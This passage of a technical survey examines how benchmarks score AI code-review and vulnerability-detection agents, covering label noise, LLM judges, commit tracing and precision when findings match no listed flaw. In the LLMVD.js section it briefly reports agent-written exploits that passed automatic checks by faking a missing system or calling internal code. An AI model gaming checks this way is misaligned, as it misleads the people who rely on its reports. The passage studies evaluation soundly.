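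It ranked 81–82% of pairs correctly for all six models. Ranking the same pairs by the models' stated verdicts, with ties broken at random, was correct for only 50–57%. So the activations contain information that distinguishes the versions, but the stated verdicts hardly reflect it.

That information may have little to do with security. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter function as the vulnerable one would beat the probe. Length explains only part of the result, because in pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%, the probe's median accuracy across 67 models was still 78%, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. But in the 125 pairs where the patch had shortened the function, the probe's median accuracy was 55%, close to chance, which suggests that it learned to recognize added code.

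Label noise affects the probe much less than it affects a verdict, because the dataset always records correctly which version came first, even if neither was ever vulnerable. A probe that detects a newly added check can therefore rank an invalid pair "correctly", while a model that correctly labels both versions safe is marked wrong. The gap between 82% and 57% arises partly for this reason and partly because ranking two functions is easier than giving a correct verdict on each.

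### Other ways to present the pairs

The same problem affects tests that show a model both versions together. *TREAT* (2025), a broad evaluation of language models on programming tasks, shows models both versions of 200 PrimeVul pairs and asks for a label for each. GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of the pairs right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions as vulnerable in 72.4%. GPT-4.1's score is consistent with the low scores in other paired tests, because a model that can see both versions may only need to work out which one has the extra check. If it assumes that exactly one is vulnerable and guesses which, it will get half the pairs right on average. A developer who wants to know whether a function is safe has no repaired version to compare it with.

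Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend choosing pairs that a reader can judge from the function's text. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use warnings from static analysers, partly does this. It uses only PrimeVul pairs with weakness types that evidence inside one function can help to reveal, such as out-of-bounds access, null pointers and division by zero, and excludes functions of more than 150 lines. But the weakness type is only a rough guide to whether the function's text is enough. The Zstandard flaw is an out-of-bounds write, but whether it can happen depends on how the rest of the library calls the function.

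It would be better to select pairs by asking security experts to judge the same isolated functions. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure human accuracy, so their results can't show how many of the failed pairs a careful reader could have judged correctly.

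## Do agents that review whole code changes get credit for the right flaw?

A review agent can read the rest of the program, so missing context is less of a problem than in a paired test. But its score depends on a written description of the target vulnerability and a grader that decides whether any of the agent's findings matches it, neither of which an ordinary paired test needs.

An agent can reject a dangerous change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to an automation platform that let users resume a paused run by sending its ID. The code that looked up the run never checked which project it belonged to, so anyone with a valid ID could open another project's saved conversation. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, blocked the change because of how a page displayed secrets. Fixing only that problem would have left the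 missing project check in place.

Errors can enter such a test at several points, and they affect recall in different directions.

| Error | Usual effect on measured recall |
|---|---|
| The test uses the wrong introducing commit | Lowers it if the flaw isn't in the change |
| The builders made the change by reversing the fix | Raises it, because the change is small and centres on the flaw |
| The target isn't a real vulnerability | Lowers it for an agent that correctly reports nothing |
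| The grader accepts any finding in the right file, or any decision to block | Raises it |
| The grader requires the exact weakness type | Lowers it |
| The grader misjudges a finding | Raises it if the grader is lenient, lowers it if strict |

These effects can be combined in one equation. Let *v* be the share of targets that are valid and *s* the share of valid targets that the agent correctly explains. The grader wrongly rejects a share *m* of correct explanations and wrongly accepts a share *w* of the agent's misses. For invalid targets, it accepts a share *q* of the reports. Then

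measured recall = *v*·[*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)·*w*] + (1 − *v*)·*q*

Suppose 95% of the targets are valid and the agent explains 70% of those. Suppose also that the grader rejects 5% of the correct explanations and accepts 5% of the misses, and that no report gets credit for an invalid target. The measured recall is then about 65%. If the grader accepted two thirds of the misses instead of 5%, the measured recall would be about 82%.

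### Which change should the agent review?

To test an agent on real code changes, researchers need to know which commit introduced each flaw, and SZZ and similar programs often pick the wrong one. In *VICBench*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two of these programs on flaws in Python, Java and C++ projects and measured F1 scores of 33% and 40%. The task is also hard for people. A programmer and a language-model agent, working separately on 100 CVEs, chose the same commit for 71 of them, and a second person had to settle the rest.

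One of the 100 flaws made pac4j, a login library for Java, accept unsigned identity tokens. The developers wrote the unsafe code in August 2016 and moved it to a new file in November 2018. Both programs traced the flaw back only to the 2018 commit. A review test could still work despite this mistake, because the 2018 change shows the unsafe lines as new code, where an agent could find them. But if the program picks a commit unrelated to the flaw, even a perfect reviewer of that change will be marked as having missed the flaw.

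Some test builders undo a fix and present the result as a new change, so they don't have to trace the commit that introduced the flaw. This makes the flaw easier to notice. In VICBench, fixes average 38.6 changed lines and the commits that introduced the flaws average 252.5, so someone reviewing a real commit has far more unrelated code to read.

Chen, Wang and colleagues included several kinds of code change in their benchmark, MalPR-Bench. The table shows how many targets their review system, PRGuard, identified when running on two language models.

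| Kind of change | Targets | Found with GPT-5.5 | Found with DeepSeek v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a protection that a real fix added | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Applies a real fix with one protection left out | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Incomplete fix from a project's history | 19 | 14 | 12 |

In the first group, the agent can see a protection disappear, while in the second it has to notice that something was never added. The researchers selected the groups differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reversal alone. But a set on which both versions score 100% can't show which is better at identifying flaws.

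### How SecPRBench checks its targets

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, the largest test on real code changes that introduced vulnerabilities. It uses 265 changes to nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine). The developers fixed all the flaws between January 2025 and June 2026. The reviewing agent gets the change, its commit message and the full source code, but no project history, web access or description of the flaw.

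A language-model agent, usually Claude Sonnet 5, traced each flaw to its introducing commit and wrote the target description. Yang and colleagues then tested the result, in most cases by running one proof of concept on three versions of the program:

1. The version before the introducing change, which must not fail.
2. The version after the change, which must fail in a way that matches the described cause.
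3. The version with the later fix added, which must not fail.

Of the 265 cases, 217 passed mechanical checks, mainly this one. People judged the other 48 using the source code and any available test results. Some of these flaws are races that a test run may not trigger, and some old versions no longer run properly. In one case from the font library FreeType, a debugger showed the program reading a point outside the character's outline, but AddressSanitizer reported nothing because the old version had allocated more memory than it needed.

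Seven of the 48 are failed repairs, so the flaw was there before and after the change. In one, SQLite's developers added a length check for zip archives, but the check used a header size of 30 bytes where the code needed 46. A reviewer should notice that the repair doesn't work, even though the change didn't create the flaw.

These checks give much better evidence about the code than a traced commit alone. They give weaker evidence that the written description is accurate. A crash can fit a description that gets some details wrong, and Yang and colleagues did not check every description by hand. A mistake in a description could make the grader reject a correct finding.

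### Right file, wrong flaw

SecPRBench uses another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, as its judge. The judge first writes three to six conditions that distinguish the target flaw from similar bugs, such as what triggers it and which check is missing. It then looks for a finding that meets those conditions and confirms that the flaw is present in the reviewed code.

One target is in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. The code change made a table-filling function expect table numbers from one numbering scheme, while an unchanged caller still sent numbers from another. The function could therefore write to the wrong table. An agent gets credit if it explains this mismatch, even if it can't show how to exploit it. It gets no credit for a general warning about a missing bounds check on the same call.

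The table compares recall under this rule with estimated recall if the grader accepted any finding in a file that contains the flaw. The estimate also counts as detections the misses in which the agent reported something in such a file, and it assumes that every credited finding named such a file.

| Model | Recall, judged by mechanism | Recall, judged by file (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 95% |
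| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 91% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 80% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 80% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 74% |

Matching by file would raise average recall from 63% to 88%. It would more than double MiniMax's score and move GLM from third place to first. The differences among the top four in the first column are not statistically significant.

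The eight models missed targets 779 times in all. In 68% of those misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but described a different mechanism. In 22% it reported nothing, and in 9% it reported problems only in other files. The agent failed to open a relevant file in fewer than 2% of misses, which isn't surprising, since the change nearly always includes one.

An agent can come close to identifying a flaw and still explain it wrongly. In one example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request with a pointer to memory that curl frees when it closes the connection, so later code could read freed memory. All eight agents reported a problem in the file. Four said the program failed to free the memory, which is nearly the opposite problem, and the three GPT models called the line a logic bug. GLM noticed that the pointer led into memory owned by the connection, but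 concluded that this was a leak and a possible future hazard. The judge rejected GLM's report, and Yang and colleagues agreed when they checked it.

The agents also reviewed each change with the later repair added. In 74.9% of these scans, they still reported something in a file that had held the flaw. A grader that matched reports to flaws by file would record a detection for about 88% of the flawed changes and 75% of the repaired ones, so most of its detections would be weak evidence that the flaw was there.

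The judge credited no finding on any repaired change, but the agents may still have wrongly reported that the old flaw was there. The judge is told which changes are repaired, and its rules require the flaw to be present, so it should reject such reports. A test for these false claims would have to count every report that describes the old flaw, whether or not the flaw is present.

Some indirect evidence suggests that agents notice repairs. Agents reported nothing on the repaired version of a change 44% of the time when their only finding on the flawed version was correct, compared with 16% when it was wrong.

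Scoring only the decision to block a change has a similar effect to matching by file. Of 31 dangerous changes in MalPR-Bench, CodeRabbit blocked 24 (77%) but identified the target flaw in 16 (52%). The difference was largest for flaws that consist of a missing check, where CodeRabbit blocked nine of 14 changes and identified the target flaw in three.

PRGuard, running on DeepSeek, blocked 22 of the 31 changes and identified 22 targets. The comparison with CodeRabbit favours PRGuard, because Chen, Wang and colleagues had used an earlier run of PRGuard to discover 12 of the flaws. On the other 19 changes, PRGuard and CodeRabbit each identified 12 targets. The changes containing the flaws PRGuard had discovered also make up most of those that CodeRabbit blocked without identifying the target, so the gap between blocking and identifying depends heavily on which flaws are chosen as targets.

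### How often is the judge wrong?

Yang and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same reports. The two judges agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports that contained at least one finding. The researchers then checked 50 verdicts by hand, with help from a language model.

| Verdicts checked | Number | Claude Opus 5.5 right | Claude Sonnet 4.6 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges agreed (random sample) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
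| Judges disagreed (selected) | 25 | 21 | 4 |

A perfect result on 25 verdicts where the judges agree is encouraging, but the error rate on such verdicts could still be as high as about 13%. The disagreements weren't a random sample, so the table can't be used to estimate either judge's overall accuracy.

In the four disagreements that Opus got wrong, it gave credit too easily, for instance by filling in a missing step of the explanation or combining partial findings that described different mechanisms. Such errors raise recall. Sonnet was sometimes too strict about wording. One agent reported that curl didn't clear an old Referer header (which tells a website what page a visitor came from) and would reuse it, but called the problem a dangling pointer and cited a different line. Sonnet rejected the report over those differences. Opus accepted it because the main cause was right, and the human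 check supported Opus.

Opus was also one of the models tested. Replacing Sonnet with Opus as judge changed seven verdicts on Opus's own reports, four in its favour and three against, while GPT-6 sol gained eight detections overall. Opus therefore doesn't seem to have favoured its own reports more than Sonnet did. But both judges come from Anthropic, so this comparison couldn't reveal a preference they share.

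All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, which may be another sign of faulty targets or grading. If their misses were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be less than one. The 23 may just be hard to find, since 13 are logic errors, which the models found less often than memory errors. But the flaw descriptions could also be wrong or too demanding, or the judge could have made the same mistake on every report.

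Anthropic's Defending Code, a program that organises a security review in several steps, found six of the 23 targets when running on Opus 5.5. Its successful reports on those six contained 14 to 32 findings each, which gives a lenient judge more chances to see a match. If the remaining 17 targets were all invalid, removing them would raise Grok's recall from 78.1% to 83.5%, but most of the weaker models' misses would still remain.

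### Matching by weakness type

ArenaJS, a benchmark of 1,437 JavaScript projects, matches findings to targets by comparing weakness types, so a program can do the matching without a judge model. *Large Language Models Cannot Reliably Detect Vulnerabilities in JavaScript* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on the versions of each project from before and after its fix. To get credit at the project level, a model had to flag the vulnerable version and name the right type of weakness. At the function level, it also had to name the right file and function.

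The benchmark has a complete set and a "denoised" set, which keeps a project only if its fix changed a single function or the NVD's analysis named the function or file. These criteria are close to PrimeVul's labelling rules. The table gives each model's F1 in per cent.

| Model | Project, complete | Project, denoised | Function, complete | Function, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6 | 36.6 | 18.5 | 18.0 |
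| Claude 4.5 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 34.7 | 34.8 | 24.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini Flash | 30.1 | 29.9 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 29.8 | 29.3 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 15.7 | 15.2 |

No score differs by more than 1.2 points, and the function-level scores are all slightly lower on the denoised set. The scoring rule may explain why they are lower. A model gets credit if it names any one of the listed functions, so a harmless function that the fix also changed gives it an extra chance to match. Denoising removes such functions, which makes the test a little harder.

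The comparison can't isolate the effect of label noise, because the two sets contain different mixes of projects. It is also unclear whether the sets overlap. Fei and colleagues describe the denoised set as part of the complete one, but give sizes of 237 and 1,200, which add up to the full 1,437. If the sets share no projects, chance alone could easily move recall by three points, so it would be surprising for all seven models to score so similarly on both.

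The rule for matching weakness types had a much larger effect than switching to the denoised set. For a flaw in deep-override, a small library that merges JavaScript objects, the NVD, Mend.io and Snyk each list a different weakness type (CWE number). Because of such disagreements, Fei and colleagues count related types as a match. When they required the exact CWE number, GPT-5's project-level F1 fell from 32.1% to 14.6%. Elsewhere the paper gives 26.8% for strict matching, but even that drop is many times larger than the 0.3 points GPT-5 lost on the denoised set.

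Accepting related types means a model can get credit for naming the right type even if it misidentifies the flaw. GPT-5-Codex correctly reported an SQL injection (a way for an attacker to insert database commands) in one project, but attributed it to a function that built its query safely. It got credit at the project level but not at the function level.

### Disputed targets in EVMbench

Targets can be invalid even if they don't come from CVEs. EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Its builders took the targets from 40 security audits. Most were public contests in which auditors compete to find flaws, and a few came from the audit process for a new blockchain called Tempo. In the detection test, an agent reads the contracts and scores by reporting the flaws that human auditors listed, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench*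 (2026).

In March 2026, OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart-contract security company, disputed four targets that the benchmark rated as high severity. All four are in Tempo's contracts:

- An attacker could supposedly withdraw too much by calling a function again before the first call finished. OpenZeppelin points out that every call still reduces the attacker's balance, and the whole transaction fails if the balance runs out.
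- A signed payment voucher could supposedly work on a second network. The signature covers the network's identity, so it would be invalid there.
- A subtraction could supposedly wrap round to a huge number and let an attacker drain a deposit. In the version of the Solidity language that the contract uses, such a subtraction cancels the transaction.
- A user could supposedly cancel an order twice and get two refunds. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without one.

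OpenZeppelin sells security audits and was preparing its own AI security service, so it had a commercial reason to criticise a rival's benchmark. But its objections refer to specific lines of public code, which other researchers can check. OpenAI appears not to have replied publicly. Its page now lists 117 vulnerabilities, while The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported 120 at launch. OpenAI gives no reason for the change, so the lower number isn't evidence that the company accepted the objections.

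If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent that correctly ignores these four claims loses credit for four targets. An agent that repeats the auditors' mistake gains credit, because the grader compares its report with the list. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score at launch, 45.6%. Without the four targets, its score would be about 47% if it had reported none of them and about 44% if it had reported all four. OpenZeppelin says that four errors are enough to reorder a leaderboard, which is plausible for agents with similar scores. But even without those targets, the best agent would have missed more than half of the rest.

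The number of invalid targets in the rest of EVMbench is unknown. OpenZeppelin reviewed only audits from after August 2025, to avoid reports that the models might have seen in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that about 36 of the 40 code repositories are older than that. The error rate in Tempo's audits may not apply to the public contests, which had a different review process.

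OpenAI checked many of the flaws by experiment. It confirmed that those in its repair test could be exploited, and an agent succeeds in its attack test only by taking money from a contract on a private blockchain. OpenAI doesn't mention requiring a working attack for every flaw in the detection test. Peng and colleagues built a smaller set from 22 real attacks in which someone lost money, so those flaws were almost certainly exploitable.

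They also tested EVMbench's grading method with three judge models and found it 99.2% accurate. Newer judges were less likely to give agents unearned credit. This suggests that the judge adds little error to EVMbench scores, but a judge can match reports to the list accurately even if some of the listed flaws aren't real.

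## Is a finding that matches no CVE a false alarm?

Most tests count an agent's discovery of an unlisted vulnerability as a false alarm, even though a "safe" label usually means only that nobody has reported a flaw. Lists probably omit real flaws much more often than they include false ones, because a "vulnerable" label comes with a report or a fix that someone can check. False entries may still occur, and OpenZeppelin objected that some of the flaws listed in EVMbench aren't real.

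### Flaws that came to light later in Firefox

The Firefox study by Croft, Babar and Chen shows how incomplete such records can be. They sorted the vulnerabilities in each of the 22 releases from version 63 to 84 into three groups.

| Group | How the researchers recognised it | Total | Average per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Mozilla announced it with the next release | 443 | 20 |
| Silent | Developers fixed it but Mozilla never announced it as a security flaw | 474 | 22 |
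| Latent | Someone found it in a later release, and the same faulty lines were already in this one | 1,341 | 61 |

The average release had 20 known vulnerabilities and 83 hidden ones. A dataset built from Mozilla's announcements at the time would have included only the known ones. The totals seem to include a long-lived flaw once for every release that contained it, so they overstate the number of distinct flaws.

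The hidden group is also incomplete. The researchers could trace a flaw to earlier releases only if its fix deleted or changed lines, so they left out flaws whose fix only added code. They searched for silent fixes by keyword, which misses bug reports with unusual wording. For version 65, they had about two more years of discoveries to use, but flaws in the last releases had less time to be found.

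Compared with the reported flaws, more of the hidden flaws were in the folders for media and for communication between processes (chi-square test, p < 0.001). Use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, stayed hidden for an average of 246 days and buffer overflows for 209 days, but faulty input checks for only 26 days. Incomplete labels would therefore penalise an agent that is good at finding memory errors more than one that is good at finding faulty input checks. A single error rate for "safe" labels, like the *b* in the earlier formulas, can't capture this difference.

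Croft, Babar and Chen also trained a classifier on the reported vulnerabilities and tested it on later releases. On average, it flagged 53% of the reported vulnerabilities and 56% of the hidden ones. Even when the known hidden vulnerabilities were counted as correct findings, only 2.7% of its warnings were correct, so most of its apparent false alarms were probably mistakes.

### How a better agent can get a lower score

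Suppose a repository has 20 real vulnerabilities and the test lists only ten of them. Two agents review it, with these invented results:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws found | 5 | 9 |
| Unlisted flaws found | 2 | 8 |
| Actual false alarms | 3 | 3 |
| Measured precision | 50% | 45% |
| True precision | 70% | 85% |

The stronger agent finds more real flaws and raises no more false alarms, yet its measured precision is lower because eight of the flaws it finds aren't on the list. Scoring unmatched findings as errors could lead a company to choose the worse agent.

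Even a carefully built list can be incomplete. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) verified an exploit for each of the 108 vulnerabilities in their benchmark, which covers 20 open-source web applications. The AI tools they tested still reported at least seven real vulnerabilities that weren't on the list, all of types the benchmark covers. The team therefore treats measured precision as a lower bound. They all work for Snyk, whose own code analyser was in the test and reported none of the seven, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate this number.

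A finding can also fail to match because the tool gives the wrong location for a listed flaw. For most of the 108 vulnerabilities, a tool had to identify both the point where an attacker's input enters the program and the dangerous operation it reaches, each to within two lines. OpenAI's scanner Codex Security, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 34 vulnerabilities under this rule. With a tolerance of ten lines, it would have matched 37 more, because it typically pointed to a line above the dangerous call. Many of its unmatched findings therefore probably described listed flaws.

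### Airbnb's test on its own vulnerabilities

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, chose not to score precision. They work at Airbnb and tested three models on confirmed vulnerabilities in the company's code. Outside researchers in its bug bounty programme, security firms hired to attack its systems, and its own engineers had found the flaws. Most of these flaws would never appear in a CVE-based dataset.

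In the first of two tests, the agent reviewed 40 pull requests, one at a time, that had each introduced a vulnerability. A language model proposed the pull request responsible for each flaw, and one of the authors confirmed it by hand. In the second test, the agent examined 49 repository states, again one at a time, each from just before a fix. A language model had checked that it could detect the flaw before the fix but not after. The agent received a list of files to audit, apparently the ones the fix later modified, so this test was easier than an unaided search of the repository.

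A judge model, GPT-5.5, read the agent's findings and the internal description of the flaw, then judged whether a developer who acted on the findings would have largely removed the flaw. The table gives the share of flaws each model discovered under the company's normal instructions, with 95% intervals.

| Model | 40 pull requests | 49 repository states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
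| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri then had a language model revise the instructions after studying the failures. GPT-5.5's rates rose to 57.5% and 67.3%, but both gains could be due to chance. Of the seven comparisons they tested for significance, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on pull requests was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

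These rates measure only recall. Airbnb's list contains only flaws that someone had reported and the company had confirmed, so Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri don't count an unmatched finding as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues also decline to measure precision with SecPRBench.

This choice greatly affects how Sonnet's results on the repository states are read. Sonnet failed to report the known flaw in nine cases, and the judge presumably returned "unknown" for five others. In those nine cases, Sonnet reported an average of five other findings, about 45 in total. In one case, the known flaw exposed private messages through an endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests). Sonnet instead reported eight findings about missing permission checks on five related endpoints in the same service.

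Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri conclude that Sonnet found "multiple real vulnerabilities on most of those instances", but they don't report checking the findings individually. The evidence shows only that the findings were specific and plausible. A test that scored precision would have counted all 45 as false alarms, although nobody knows how many actually were.

Unlisted flaws mattered much less in the pull-request test, where Sonnet and GPT-5.5 each reported nothing in 74% of their misses, and Opus in 90%. The agent's instructions for that test were to report only problems that the change introduced and to leave out theoretical ones. The number of unmatched findings therefore depends on the instructions and the amount of code as well as the model.

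The results come from one company and from single runs. With 40 or 49 cases, one verdict changes a rate by two percentage points or more. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and its verdicts have not been compared with human ones at scale. The list also reflects what bounty hunters and testers tend to look for. Permission flaws were so common in it that the sample was adjusted to include more of the other types.

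### Marking code that only looks vulnerable

If test builders also mark code they have judged safe, a scanner that flags it has raised a false alarm, provided the judgement is correct. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) did this for 26 small Python web applications, most of them written to teach people about security flaws. It labelled 676 real vulnerabilities and 120 "traps", which look dangerous but aren't. In one trap, a login function passes user input into a database query, which looks like an SQL injection, but the database library inserts the input safely, so an attacker can't use it to change the query.

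Pellew and Raza tested 15 scanners. A finding matches an entry if it names the right file, an accepted weakness type and a line within ten lines of the marked code. They rank the scanners by F3, a version of F1 that gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall ÷ (9 × precision + recall)

| Scanner | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialised security scanner | 38.8% | 80.9% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
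| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language-model agent | 78.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language-model agent | 77.4% | 49.1% | 60.1 | 51.0 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Language-model agent | 92.7% | 26.3% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Semgrep | Static analyser | 20.5% | 17.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk Code | Static analyser | 28.2% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| SonarQube | Static analyser | 61.1% | 6.5% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

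Pellew and Raza sell Kolega.Dev, which ranks first under F3 but sixth under F1. They disclose this and have published their labels and the scanners' output, so other researchers can rescore the results.

A tester can calculate each scanner's false positive rate as the share of the 120 traps it flags, and compare scanners on the same safe code. Most tests of review agents have no denominator for this rate. The traps also guard against a scanner that has memorised which files contain flaws, because many files could contain both a flaw and a trap.

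But the traps can't show whether findings elsewhere in the code are correct. RealVuln counts every finding that matches neither a vulnerability nor a trap as a false positive, just as a test without traps would. Kolega.Dev's recall implies that it found about 547 of the listed vulnerabilities, and its precision implies about 1,410 findings in all, so about 863 counted as false positives. Even if it flagged all 120 traps, about 743 findings matched neither list. If all 743 were real flaws, its precision would be about 91% instead of 39%.

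The true figure is probably much closer to 39%. The applications total only about 20,000 lines of code, and people reviewed them by hand, so it would be surprising if the reviewers had missed more flaws than they listed. Some of the 743 findings may also be repeated reports of listed flaws, since each entry can match only one finding. Checking a random sample of these findings by hand would show whether this estimate is right.

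The reported precision would also be hard to reproduce on ordinary software. RealVuln's applications have about one listed flaw for every 30 lines, so a warning has a good chance of being near a real vulnerability. The traps contain only code that the labellers expected a scanner to misjudge, but a language model may invent a problem in code that no person would find suspicious.

### How many unmatched findings turn out to be real?

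Answering this question requires checking the findings. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes LLMVD.js, an agent system that looks for four types of vulnerability in JavaScript packages, then writes and runs an exploit for each suspected flaw. Its developers tried it on 260 packages that were published or updated in December 2025 and contained text patterns associated with dangerous code. They inspected by hand every exploit that passed an automatic check.

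| Type of flaw | Packages tested | Flagged | Exploit passed automatic check | Exploit valid on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) | 65 | 44 | 37 | 6 |
| Command injection | 65 | 28 | 26 | 17 |
| Code injection | 65 | 20 | 17 | 12 |
| Prototype pollution (changes to properties that JavaScript objects share) | 65 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 260 | 112 | 84 | 36 |

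Of the flagged packages, 32% had a confirmed vulnerability. Exploits had to be inspected as well as run, because 48 of the 84 that seemed to work failed the inspection. In some of these, the agent had replaced built-in functions to imitate a system that wasn't there, and in others it had called internal code or test scripts outside the package's public interface. The developers say their strict rules probably excluded some real flaws. By the time of writing, three package maintainers had acknowledged a report.

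LLMVD.js did far better on 259 packages from a private collection. Another tool had already found a route from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation in each package, but none had a CVE or a public exploit. LLMVD.js flagged 257 of them and produced a valid exploit for 244, or 95% of those it flagged. Some packages had no CVE because few people download them, and others because their developers expected the calling program to clean the input first. A test that counted only CVEs as real vulnerabilities would have scored all 244 as false alarms.

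In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had no list of known flaws to match findings against. They ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on about 150 files of a real program that passes requests to language models. Each model first reviewed its own findings and dropped any that failed this review. A model from a different family then checked the remaining findings against the source code, and the researchers tried to confirm them with a proof of concept.

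The checks confirmed 265 distinct security flaws, none of them public at the time of the scan. Among security findings that passed a model's own review, the share that the checks rejected or left unresolved ranged from 5.5% for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5% for MiniMax M3, so the checks confirmed about two thirds or more of each model's findings. The best combination found 60.4% of the 265 flaws over its two runs. Its true recall may be lower, because the total leaves out any flaw that every model missed.

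Developers would probably accept a smaller share of the findings than these confirmed shares suggest. The program's maintainers had not ruled on the 265 flaws, and Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that the maintainers might consider some of them acceptable risks or already block them with protections outside the code. The agents also found 511 ordinary bugs. A crash is a vulnerability if an attacker can cause it, but only a bug if the cause is a faulty internal configuration file. An auditor can therefore report a real defect that matches no CVE and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability.

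Asking the model to sort its own findings is an unreliable substitute for checking them. Of the 1,232 reports that the models had rejected, later review judged 680 (55%) correct, although many of these duplicated a finding that the model had kept. The result also depends on what the model is asked. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that filter warnings from static analysers, points out that an agent may rightly reject the stated reason for a warning but notice a different real flaw in the same code.

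### The cost of giving every finding the benefit of the doubt

If unmatched findings never count against an agent, it can improve its recall by reporting everything that looks suspicious. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* how many findings can go unchecked. They asked six models to examine four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability, using five prompts and running each combination three times. The models produced 360 reports with more than 1,600 findings, including 48 in a single report by Claude Opus 4.6.

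About 167 of the 360 reports identified the known flaw. If each did so in a single finding, about one finding in ten matched a known flaw. Neef and colleagues didn't have time to check the unmatched findings, so they gave no precision figure. They assume many of these findings are invalid, which is reasonable but untested.

Let *M* be the number of findings that match a listed flaw, *U* the number that don't, and *r* the share of unmatched findings that are real. Then

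true precision = (*M* + *r*·*U*) ÷ (*M* + *U*)

The usual scoring rule counts every unmatched finding as false (*r* = 0), which gives a precision of about 10% for the WordPress study. Counting them all as real (*r* = 1) gives 100%. If a third of the unmatched findings were real, as with the flagged JavaScript packages, precision would be about 40%, and most of the warnings would still waste developers' time.

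An agent can have a high rate of false alarms and still make valuable discoveries. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that eight models produced many false positives when they examined the source code of test applications. It also reports that the researchers' own approach found more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including parts of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines. Readers can't tell from the number of discoveries how many wrong reports someone had to read to find them.

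A tester can estimate *r* from a random sample of the unmatched findings. Reviewing 100 of the roughly 1,400 in the WordPress test would give *r* to within about 10 percentage points and precision to within about nine. Comparing the six models would require a separate sample from each, because a model that reports 48 problems may have a much lower *r* than one that reports three. The tester also couldn't reuse a value of *r* from another test, since the confirmed share of packages flagged by LLMVD.js was 32% in one collection and 95% in the other.

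## Which ways of building a test set reduce the noise, and what do they leave out?

Dataset builders have tried four remedies for wrong labels. PrimeVul uses stricter rules for choosing functions, and CleanVul uses a language model to filter code changes. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) checked the BenchVul test set by hand. Zhang and Chen released corrected datasets that rely on running the code.

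| Test set | Remedy | Vulnerable functions | Labels judged correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | Rules | 6,968 | 86% and 92%, in two samples of 50 | 74–93% and 81–97% |
| CleanVul, score 3 or more | Language-model filter | 8,203 | 90.6%, in a sample of about 93 | 83–95% |
| BenchVul | Hand checks | 50 for each of 25 weakness types | 92%, in a sample of 275 | 88–95% |
| Zhang and Chen's release | Execution | 15,890 | 90–92%, in three samples of 100 | 83–96% |

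The 93 is an estimate of how many changes in CleanVul's audit sample scored 3 or more. All four remedies reach about 90%, and the intervals overlap too much to show that any one is more accurate. The reviewers also used different definitions, since CleanVul's asked whether a change fixed a vulnerability, while BenchVul's also required that the weakness type be correct and that a reader could understand the flaw from one function. The remedies differ more clearly in which flaws they exclude.

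### Keeping only simple fixes

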